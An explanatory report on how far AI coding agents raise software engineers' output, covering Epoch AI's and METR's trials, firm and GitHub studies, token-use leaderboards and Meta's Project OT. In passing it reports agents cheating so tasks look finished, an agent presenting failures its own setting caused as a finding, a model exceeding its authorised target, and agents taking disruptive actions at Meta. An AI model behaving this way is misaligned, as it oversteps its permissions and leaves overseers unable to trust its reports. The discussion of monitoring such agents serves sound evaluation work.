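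This kind of test can also make agents look worse than they are. Human engineers seldom get a large change accepted on the first try either, and they revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. An agent can do the same within minutes, so rejecting its first version may waste little time if the comments are easy to write. It takes more time if the reviewer has to work out what the agent did before explaining what is wrong.

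We therefore need to know how much human time a change takes from request to merge, which neither pass rates nor acceptance rates measure. An agent whose first attempts maintainers accept 40% of the time could save more labour than one with a 60% acceptance rate, if the first agent's mistakes were easier to spot and correct.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to make tests of agents more like real jobs by using work its own staff do. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate parts of his job, and the agents failed every task. Epoch AI then made this a regular test, and in October it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would.

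Epoch's staff grade the results by hand. Each task has a list of requirements, the same ones they would use to judge a colleague's work, and a model's score is the share it meets. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. The two newer models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so the index did not reflect the large difference in how well they did this work. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached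 the level Epoch expects of a contractor on a data centre analysis task.

An 82% score doesn't mean that AI has taken over 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements. If an agent's fix for the calendar bug met nine requirements out of ten but failed the tenth by corrupting customers' existing meetings, it would score 90% and still be unfit to release.

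The most worrying failures were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own limit had caused them. Engineers also sometimes blame a product for a fault in their test, but a good engineer would be suspicious if a fifth of the results were blank.

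Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, but its chart contained so much information that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer produced a simple one. On research tasks in November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that an agent may not review its own code well.

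The models did better at clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis. Since Epoch is a research group, its test probably understates how much of an engineer's work agents can do. But it gives some idea of how they handle the less clearly defined parts of the job, such as noticing that a result makes no sense or deciding what a reader needs to see.

Epoch's choice of tasks also lowers the scores. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents master, agents will continue to fail the remaining ones even as they take over more of the organisation's work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies to work that Epoch hasn't yet managed to hand over to agents.

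### How much supervision does a cheating agent need?

Agents sometimes cheat to make a task look finished, as they can in training. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that automated monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases. METR now searches every set of results for signs of cheating, has several people check the suspicious runs, and corrects the scores. Firms that use agents don't get these checks unless they set them up themselves.

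How much checking an agent needs depends on how often it cheats. If a team delegated 100 tasks a month, an agent that cheated on 1% of them would produce about one dishonest result, and an agent that cheated on half would produce 50. The rate could be higher on long tasks where an honest solution is hard to find.

If an agent cheats on one task in a hundred, a team can't be sure of finding the cheat without checking every task. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours. The team might reasonably check only the risky changes, such as those that touch payments or customers' data, and accept an occasional cheat elsewhere. If the agent cheated half the time, the team would have to check everything and might do better to write the code itself.

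Agents also make ordinary mistakes, so most firms would review their work anyway. Cheating makes the review harder because the code passes its tests and the agent's summary may describe a fix that doesn't exist. An ordinary mistake usually leaves a failing test or an error message.

Agents can also do things nobody authorised. When OpenAI tested its models on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in its released product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so it covers a particular kind of failure, and Astra's result doesn't rule out others. Most firms will probably keep restricting what an agent can access, especially in systems their customers use.

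### Which parts of the job have the tests covered?

For a bug like the late calendar reminders, the evidence is strongest for the middle of the job and thin at both ends.

| Part of the job | What agents can do on current evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding the cause of a clearly described bug | Do it unaided in most benchmark cases |
| Writing the fix | Do it unaided in most benchmark cases |
| Writing new tests | Do it with supervision |
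| Getting the change through review | Do it with supervision |
| Reviewing a colleague's change | Little direct evidence |
| Releasing the change | Little direct evidence |
| Watching for problems afterwards | Do some of it with supervision |
| Deciding how the app should behave | Little direct evidence, and poor results on similar work |
| Keeping the code healthy for years | No direct evidence |

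SWE-bench and its successors give the agent a bug report and leave it to locate the fault, so agents get credit for finding the cause. But the people who write those reports often know how the software works. A user complaint such as "My reminders are late" is a much worse starting point, and an agent may have to ask the user which meetings are affected before it can reproduce the problem.

Writing tests needs supervision because an agent that misunderstands a bug can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its faulty code will pass. The closest evidence on monitoring is that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs. Monitoring a calendar app has different consequences, because a missed fault reaches customers instead of wasting computing time.

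Evidence on how well agents handle releases may remain limited, even if they would be good at it, because many firms don't allow agents to release software. Deciding how the app should behave is harder to test because two good engineers can disagree. Epoch's trial and METR's judgement tasks come closest to testing this, and agents did badly on both.

Long-term maintenance is the largest gap in the evidence. Benchmarks usually give the agent a fresh copy of the codebase for each problem and discard the result, so the agent doesn't have to fix problems caused by its own earlier shortcuts. Testing whether agents can maintain software would require leaving them in charge of the same product for a year or more, and by then newer models would have replaced them.

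## Do engineers ship more software with coding agents?

Engineers who use coding agents ship more software, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in the code they write. At one firm that set out to double its engineers' output, pull requests per engineer did double. Among developers who work publicly on GitHub, the main website for hosting code, AI tools nearly tripled coding activity but raised releases by only about 30%. The best-known experiment found that AI slowed engineers down, but it tested tools from early 2025 that are now badly out of date.

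### METR's two experiments

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers. They regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real bugs and features they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

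The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

This is strong evidence about cause, because the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random. The developers had also defined each task beforehand, so writing longer code or splitting one job into three couldn't inflate the result. But the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict reviewers, and the developers knew things about the code that no one had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking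 its work.

Google had found the opposite a year earlier. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) assigned 96 of the company's engineers a task, and those with AI finished in about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide. An assigned task probably removes much of the advantage that METR's developers had from knowing their own projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't show that AI helped.

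METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another said "my head's going to explode" from doing too much without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

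Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to an hour each and doesn't help with the rest, so all ten take 25 hours instead of 40. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, METR measures no gain. Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken them, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

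The first trial is a good reason not to trust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew that people's beliefs had differed from the measured results in the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

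### A firm that ordered twice the output

Company records avoid some of these problems, because they show what engineers did without anyone having to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

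The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more, so new hires don't explain the rise. Output barely changed when the order went out, and the firm took ten months to reach its target.

To work out how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by a factor of 1.3 and the colleagues' by a factor of 1.1. Since 1.3 ÷ 1.1 is about 1.18, the method attributes an increase of about 18% to AI.

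On this basis, He and colleagues estimate that AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive by April 2026, measured by pull requests. Starting to use AI gave them about 12%, and the rest came with accumulated use. The remainder of the doubling came in early 2026, for everyone at once. It might have come from better models, AI tools not recorded in the usage logs, or something unrelated to AI. AI therefore multiplied the firm's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

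The study did not assign AI at random, so even the lower figure is uncertain. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before throughout their first nine months with AI, while the lightest users gained nothing. But productive people may use AI more. Treating the effect as a single step at adoption gave estimates from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The company was also close to ideal for AI, with no limits on what engineers could spend, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

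Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old, large projects.

A pull request can contain anything from a corrected typo to a new product, so their number is a poor measure of value. The firm's engineers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, but engineers often fix a bad change with another change instead of undoing it. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8, at April's level of AI use). The researchers couldn't tell whether these were old bugs that people finally had time to fix or new bugs that AI had written.

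### From code to releases to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages. They paired each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, before agents were common, and compared how their activity changed. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that do a task alone. The table gives the combined effect about five to seven months after adoption.

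| What they counted | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 for commits is the 180% increase that news reports usually quote. It adds together separate estimates for the three tools, and the autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022, so there may be no single group of developers that saw the whole increase. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

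People may adopt a new tool just as they get busy, which would make any tool appear to increase output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Commits rose 109% after developers adopted agents that work alongside them, so busy periods could explain part of that increase but not most of it.

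Large percentage gains among people who code very little also raise the averages. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, the same as going from 50 to 100. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. The 62% figure is probably closer to the gain for people who write software for a living.

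The evidence on experience, which is different from activity on GitHub, is mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research, using data up to the end of 2024, which found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% but had hardly helped beginners. At the firm with the doubling target, the gains were similar across ranks, from ordinary engineers to the most senior. Managers gained the most, apparently because AI let people who had almost stopped coding start again.

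The two 2026 studies differ on whether better models help. In the GitHub study, Claude Code's effect on early adopters' commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the study by He and colleagues, AI users showed no extra gain after that release or two others. But by then few of the firm's developers worked without AI, leaving a very small comparison group, so the GitHub result seems more informative.

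Releases are an imperfect measure of shipped software. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks makes 26 releases a year whether each contains three improvements or thirty. Many companies also update their products continuously and never publish a release on GitHub. The study covers only public projects, so it misses most of the software that firms write for customers or for themselves. The amount of new software reaching users could therefore have increased by well over 30%.

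The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions also rose strongly. But people didn't use the new apps more in total. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

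Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or people can't find them. People also have limited time to spend on their phones, so doubling the number of apps wouldn't double their use, even if every app were excellent. And the totals cover only new apps. If an agent fixed late reminders in an existing calendar app, millions of people might benefit without downloading a new app.

### Why a tenfold gain in coding shrinks

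Suppose coding, including diagnosing faults and writing tests, takes up 40% of an engineer's time, as it did for the calendar bug. If *s* is the share of time spent on coding, and coding becomes *k* times as fast while everything else stays the same, then:

*speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)*

If *s* is 0.4 and *k* is 10, the job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the time it used to, so the engineer works about 1.56 times as fast. Instant coding would raise that only to about 1.67, so a better coding agent would add little.

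The other 60% goes on work that faster coding doesn't shorten, and some of it grows when there is more code. A colleague has to read each change. Someone has to try the app on an old phone, where the reminders might behave differently. If three engineers with agents all alter the file that stores meeting times on the same afternoon, they have to agree whose version goes in first. Deciding what to build may be the hardest part to speed up, because a team often has to show users a feature and wait to see whether they like it. If reviewing and coordinating the extra code added a tenth of the original working time, the speed-up would fall from 1.56 to 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74).

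Demirer and colleagues built a more general version of this argument, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They chose the model's two parameters to fit the autocomplete data. If output at one stage rises by a factor of *A* and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage rises by:

*(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)*

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Given that increase, the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files changed, and the actual figure was 1.51. Under the formula, even unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by only 59%. The close match isn't independent confirmation, since the researchers fitted the model to the same numbers, but it does show how much a large gain can shrink from one stage to the next.

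The model was less accurate for agents when the researchers assumed that agents only wrote lines of code. For agents that work alongside a developer, it greatly underestimated the increases in files, commits and pull requests. For agents that work alone, it predicted commits well but greatly underestimated pull requests. The simple formula is also hard to reconcile with the firm that doubled its output. If AI had sped up only the coding, coding would have had to take up more than half of everyone's time (1 − 1 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 0.52), and agents would have had to do it instantly. More likely, AI had also taken over some of the other work.

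### Agents that review and test

At that firm, AI took over much of the reviewing. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

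The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment held steady at about half. Some of those approvals may follow a careful reading, but a reviewer with twice the workload is strongly tempted to skim.

Engineers didn't undo more changes after human review was reduced, which suggests that it hadn't been catching many serious faults. This is the best evidence that AI review can relieve the bottleneck, but it covers less than a year, and some faults take longer to appear. Models in Epoch AI's trial also preferred their own work, which suggests that an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

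Review also teaches engineers how the rest of the system works, a benefit that isn't measured by counting changes that were later undone. With nearly a third of pull requests getting no human review, the firm will have more and more code that nobody has read. That may not matter while agents can explain and repair it, but it would matter a great deal during an outage that the agents couldn't fix.

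There is less direct evidence on testing. Agents routinely run tests as they work, and at the same firm the group of pull requests that includes tests, documentation and code cleanup grew in line with the total. So engineers weren't neglecting this work to produce new features. Neither study measured the quality of the tests.

On GitHub, agents that work alone raised a developer's pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. The gain grew at the later stage, where it usually shrinks, because these agents carry a task through to a pull request. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards release as agents improve, and that the gap between code and shipped software may narrow.

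Suppose that reviewing and testing take up 25 points of the 60% of time that isn't spent coding. If agents make coding ten times as fast and double the speed of reviewing and testing, the job takes 0.04 + 0.125 + 0.35 = 0.515 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.94. With the faster coding alone, the speed-up would be 1.56, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.67. Firms that already code much faster with agents could therefore gain more from speeding up reviewing and testing than from speeding up coding further. Demirer also suggests, in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, that firms use smaller teams and put more effort into the end of the process.

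The AI labs may already be past these figures. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) reasons that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may not hold, since lines of code rose about six times as much as commits in the GitHub study. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public code for Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, and work that would take a long time to reproduce isn't necessarily useful.

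### What happens when usage becomes the target

A firm that rewards pull requests may get more of them without getting more software. The engineers told to double their pull requests could have split each change in two. He and his colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. Output also rose when individual developers started using AI, not when the boss announced the target. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The target doesn't seem to have distorted the count much. However, AI tends to write long-winded code, so bigger pull requests are weaker evidence than they once were.

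Targets for AI use were much easier to game. In early 2026 several large technology firms began to treat AI use as a sign of productivity and measured it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked Meta's staff by tokens used and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their rank. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of Meta's 85,000 employees. Much of this was probably repetition, because an agent rereads a task's whole history at every step.

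The employee who built the leaderboard took it down two days after the press reported on it. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their scores. Amazon had told them that the scores wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but some suspected that managers were watching anyway. Gergely's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* reports similar behaviour at Microsoft and Salesforce.

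Executives had encouraged heavy spending on tokens. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips help to produce tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If that's accurate, the tokens were well worth the money, but this was one exceptional engineer, and Bosworth didn't say how he had measured the engineer's productivity.

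DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, warns that such incentives make developers more willing to accept poor AI code without proper review, and that some hide their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead. A usage target can therefore raise usage figures while making the review bottleneck worse.

The fashion faded once companies saw what it cost. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and that an Amazon executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month (*A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades*, ABC News, 2026).

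At the firm with the doubling target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 per developer to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Measuring productivity by tokens would have greatly overstated the gain. The spending may still have been worthwhile. If an engineer costs a company $15,000 a month, $856 of AI pays for itself once it makes that engineer about 6% more productive. Meta's top token user, whose month of agents could have cost $1.4 million by Munis's estimate, would have had to do the work of more than ninety such engineers to justify that cost.

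## Have technology firms replaced engineers with AI?

Some technology firms have cut engineers and cited AI, but there is little evidence so far that AI had taken over their work. Meta came closest to deliberately replacing staff with AI. In early 2026 it planned to hand much of its staff's daily work to agents, and in May it laid off a tenth of its workforce, but it dropped a second round of cuts. At the other firms, financial trouble or too many layers of management usually explain the cuts at least as well as AI does.

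### Project OT

At their annual retreat in January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of Meta employees, while smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people supervised it. They called the plan Project OT, for Organization Transformation. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed it on 26 August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), based on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people.

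Meta executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. They planned to restructure in two waves, in May and November. Some people would move to new units and others would lose their jobs, while Meta also closed open positions and pushed out staff it rated as poor performers. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about a quarter of its workforce.

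Meta had tested parts of the idea before the retreat. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that two senior executives visited Asia in 2025 and admired how start-ups there had organised themselves around AI. Ime Archibong, a Meta product executive, then ran a pilot with five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. The pods built prototypes in four-week sprints, whereas Meta's teams normally planned six months at a time. By October, Meta was recommending the model to other teams in an "AI-Native Playbook", according to Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*.

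Under the playbook, a pod of three to five people would replace a product team of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and most middle management positions would disappear. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June 2026. Each unit head oversaw 30 to 50 people, while pod leads ran the daily work without a manager's formal authority. TechSpot reported that one pod lead complained of receiving no management training and having no access to the tools for rating staff.

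Under the plan, if a team lost 60% of its members and still did the same work, each remaining person would have to do 2.5 times as much (1 ÷ 0.4). If a pod of four replaced a team of 15, each person in the pod would have to do almost four times as much.

Small teams also make it harder to keep someone on call for overnight failures. Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, thinks a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. In a pod of five, one holiday and one illness leave three people to do everything. In *The Pulse*, Orosz agrees with Meta that engineering teams at start-ups are getting much smaller, but points out that those companies grew slowly and never had to lose experienced people in a mass layoff. He also mentions a human-resources start-up that has one engineer run each project but employs 70 engineers, so a company can have very small teams without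 having few engineers.

On the night of 19 May, hours before Meta's first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped planning for the second. Meta went ahead with the first the next day. It laid off about 8,000 people and moved another 7,000 to AI projects, according to Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Meta listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, including roughly 8,000 who were leaving. Without them, it had about 67,500, around 9% fewer than at the end of 2024.

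Product teams at Meta lost more engineers to transfers than to layoffs. Orosz reports that about 10% of engineers lost their jobs, while infrastructure and product teams had to transfer a further 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work. Many of those transferred wrote programming problems for models to practise on in reinforcement learning. They were still engineers at Meta, so their transfers don't count as replacement, although agents trained on their problems may later do some engineers' work.

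Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and accepted the two waves and the 60% figure. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that the company described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas. Meta said the 60% cuts were scenarios for certain teams, with several major units left out, and that redeployment had always been an option. It also said that it had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company and that "it was never assumed" that it would carry out every scenario.

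Parts of this account are convincing. Nearly as many people changed jobs in May as lost them, so the redeployment was real. Companies also routinely work out the effects of cuts they never make, and Meta's leaders cancelled the second wave before settling how many people it would affect. But the plan included dates for two waves and a projected loss of at least a quarter of the workforce, which went well beyond a thought experiment. Orosz suspects that Meta intended to lay off 30% to 40% of the company, though this is a guess. We can't work out the total from the 60% scenarios because nobody outside Meta knows how many teams they covered.

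### What Meta's internal figures measure

Reuters also obtained figures from internal posts comparing Meta's engineering work with a year earlier.

| Measure | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | +70% |

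*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the two figures on output to a post that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote in early June. Cornelißen reads them as the two ends of one pipeline. On this reading, Meta produced more than three times as much code as before, users got about a third more features, and the rest of the increase stalled somewhere in between.

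The two counts probably don't cover the same software. The 220% is for internal platforms and infrastructure, such as the tools Meta's engineers use to build and release apps, while the 36% is for features that users can see. If an engineer has an agent update the settings of 500 internal tools, the first count may rise by 500 and the second may not change, even though every update worked as intended. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) describes the first count as changes to Meta's "AI software platforms and infrastructure", which would make the overlap even smaller.

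Meta had also given its engineers a reason to produce more code with AI. According to Particle News, the company wanted 65% of engineers to write more than three quarters of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026, and it tied performance reviews to the impact they achieved with AI. Some of the 220% may therefore be work that engineers would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

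A large gap between code and features is still plausible, since Demirer and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between commits and releases on GitHub. But they could track the same developers from commits to releases, whereas no one can calculate from Meta's figures how much of its new code was wasted.

The 36% increase was disappointing only compared with the plan. If Meta had about as many engineers in both years and AI caused the whole increase, the company could have shipped the previous year's number of features with about 26% fewer engineers (1 − 1 ÷ 1.36). Maintaining output after a 10% cut requires a gain of only about 11% in output per engineer, while a 60% cut requires a gain of 150%. Bosworth's figures therefore undermine the most drastic scenarios much more than the May layoffs. This assumes that the new features were as valuable as the old ones and that Meta wanted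 the same number of features from fewer people rather than more from the same people.

Incidents rose by 40% while code changes to internal platforms rose by 220%, so incidents per change fell by more than half. The number of features that reached users rose by 36%, so incidents per feature hardly changed. But the total staff time spent resolving incidents rose by 70%, which is about 21% more per incident. That could be because engineers find it harder to repair code they didn't write, or because the incidents were more serious.

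The loss of staff may also have contributed. Orosz spoke to teams whose key engineers had moved to AI training work, taking their knowledge of the systems with them. But the trouble started before they left. In March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" from the increase in AI-generated code, and in April an internal post warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

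The best-known failure is weaker evidence about coding agents. In June, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant page of the Obama White House. Orosz writes that a person could take over an account just by asking the bot to change the account's email address. This happened because Meta had given the bot too much authority, and it could have happened even if people had written all of its code.

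Meta declined to comment on any of these figures.

### Why did Zuckerberg cancel the second wave?

Reuters could not find out why Zuckerberg changed his mind. He may have been disappointed with the agents, worried about a staff revolt, under pressure from investors, or reluctant to cut teams that had just lost many engineers to other work.

Zuckerberg's later remarks support the first explanation. At a company meeting in July, he told staff that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he also said Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet" and admitted mistakes in the reorganisation. The disappointing period began by early March, so it included the weeks before he cancelled the November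 cuts. Bosworth's post came after that decision, but executives could have seen similar data earlier.

The remark is a little surprising because METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing rapidly during 2026. Zuckerberg may have meant Meta's own agents, which were behind those of its rivals, or he may have expected even faster progress. He still predicted more substantial benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027.

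However, weak agents may not be the whole explanation, because he still let Meta lay off 8,000 people the next morning. The company had told staff about those layoffs in April, so it may have been too late to stop them. He may also have thought the first wave made sense as a way to save money, whatever the agents could do.

Meta's staff had been angry for months. In March, Reuters had reported that the company was considering layoffs of 20% or more. Meta called the report "speculative", and senior managers were instructed to say that jobs would "evolve". Meta then installed software on US employees' computers to record their keystrokes and mouse movements, so that AI agents could learn from the recordings how to use a computer. Many employees concluded that they were training their own replacements. They filled internal forums with complaints and replied to executives' posts with pictures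 of elephants, and efforts to organise a union grew. In Meta's half-yearly survey, the share of staff with a favourable view fell from 74% to 55%.

Meta's behaviour after the layoffs suggests that its leaders were worried about morale. Zuckerberg told the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and that they needed more stability. The company paused the tracking programme, let some of the transferred engineers return to their old teams and improved the office perks. These concessions came after the 19 May decision, so they are only indirect evidence of what Zuckerberg was thinking that night.

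Investor pressure is a less likely cause, at least of the cancellation. Some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its enormous spending on AI. Layoffs are a standard way to reassure shareholders about costs, so this pressure was a reason to go ahead with the second wave in November. It would have been a reason to cancel only if investors had begun to doubt that agents could do the work.

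The transfers made a second wave of cuts riskier and less necessary. Orosz writes that by the end of the spring some teams had shrunk by 30% to 40% and were struggling with their workload. If Meta had cut them again in November, it would have had to rely on agents to keep Facebook and Instagram running. Through the transfers, Meta had also already found thousands of people for its AI projects.

Weak agents and angry staff probably explain most of Meta's reversal, and Engadget also treats these as the likely reasons. Each problem made the other more serious, because Meta needed to keep its best engineers if agents couldn't fill in for them. Orosz argues that large layoffs make the best engineers leave first, since AI labs and other technology firms are keen to hire them.

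Zuckerberg has not ruled out a smaller Meta. His promise covered only company-wide layoffs in 2026, so he could still cut individual teams or resume company-wide layoffs in 2027. In his August essay, he predicted an abundance of jobs but also wrote that "company sizes may shrink", as they did when technology companies took over from industrial giants.

### Forum, an app that a small team built with agents

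In October, Meta described a project in which its new way of working went much better. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains how a small team used an AI agent to build Forum, a separate app for Facebook groups, from scratch.

They contrast two ways of working with an agent. In "human-in-the-loop" work, the engineer directs every step. For the late calendar reminders, the engineer would ask for a fix, run the tests, read the errors and ask again. In "human-on-the-loop" work, the engineer sets the goal, and the agent repeats those steps by itself until it has a result to show. The engineer watches, steps in if the agent goes off course, and approves the result. Several agents can work at once because none has to wait for a person between steps.

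The Forum team had only partly reached the second arrangement, which Guo and colleagues call "the target we are driving toward, not a finished state". Some stages ran without help, but others still needed an engineer in every round, and an engineer approved everything the team shipped.

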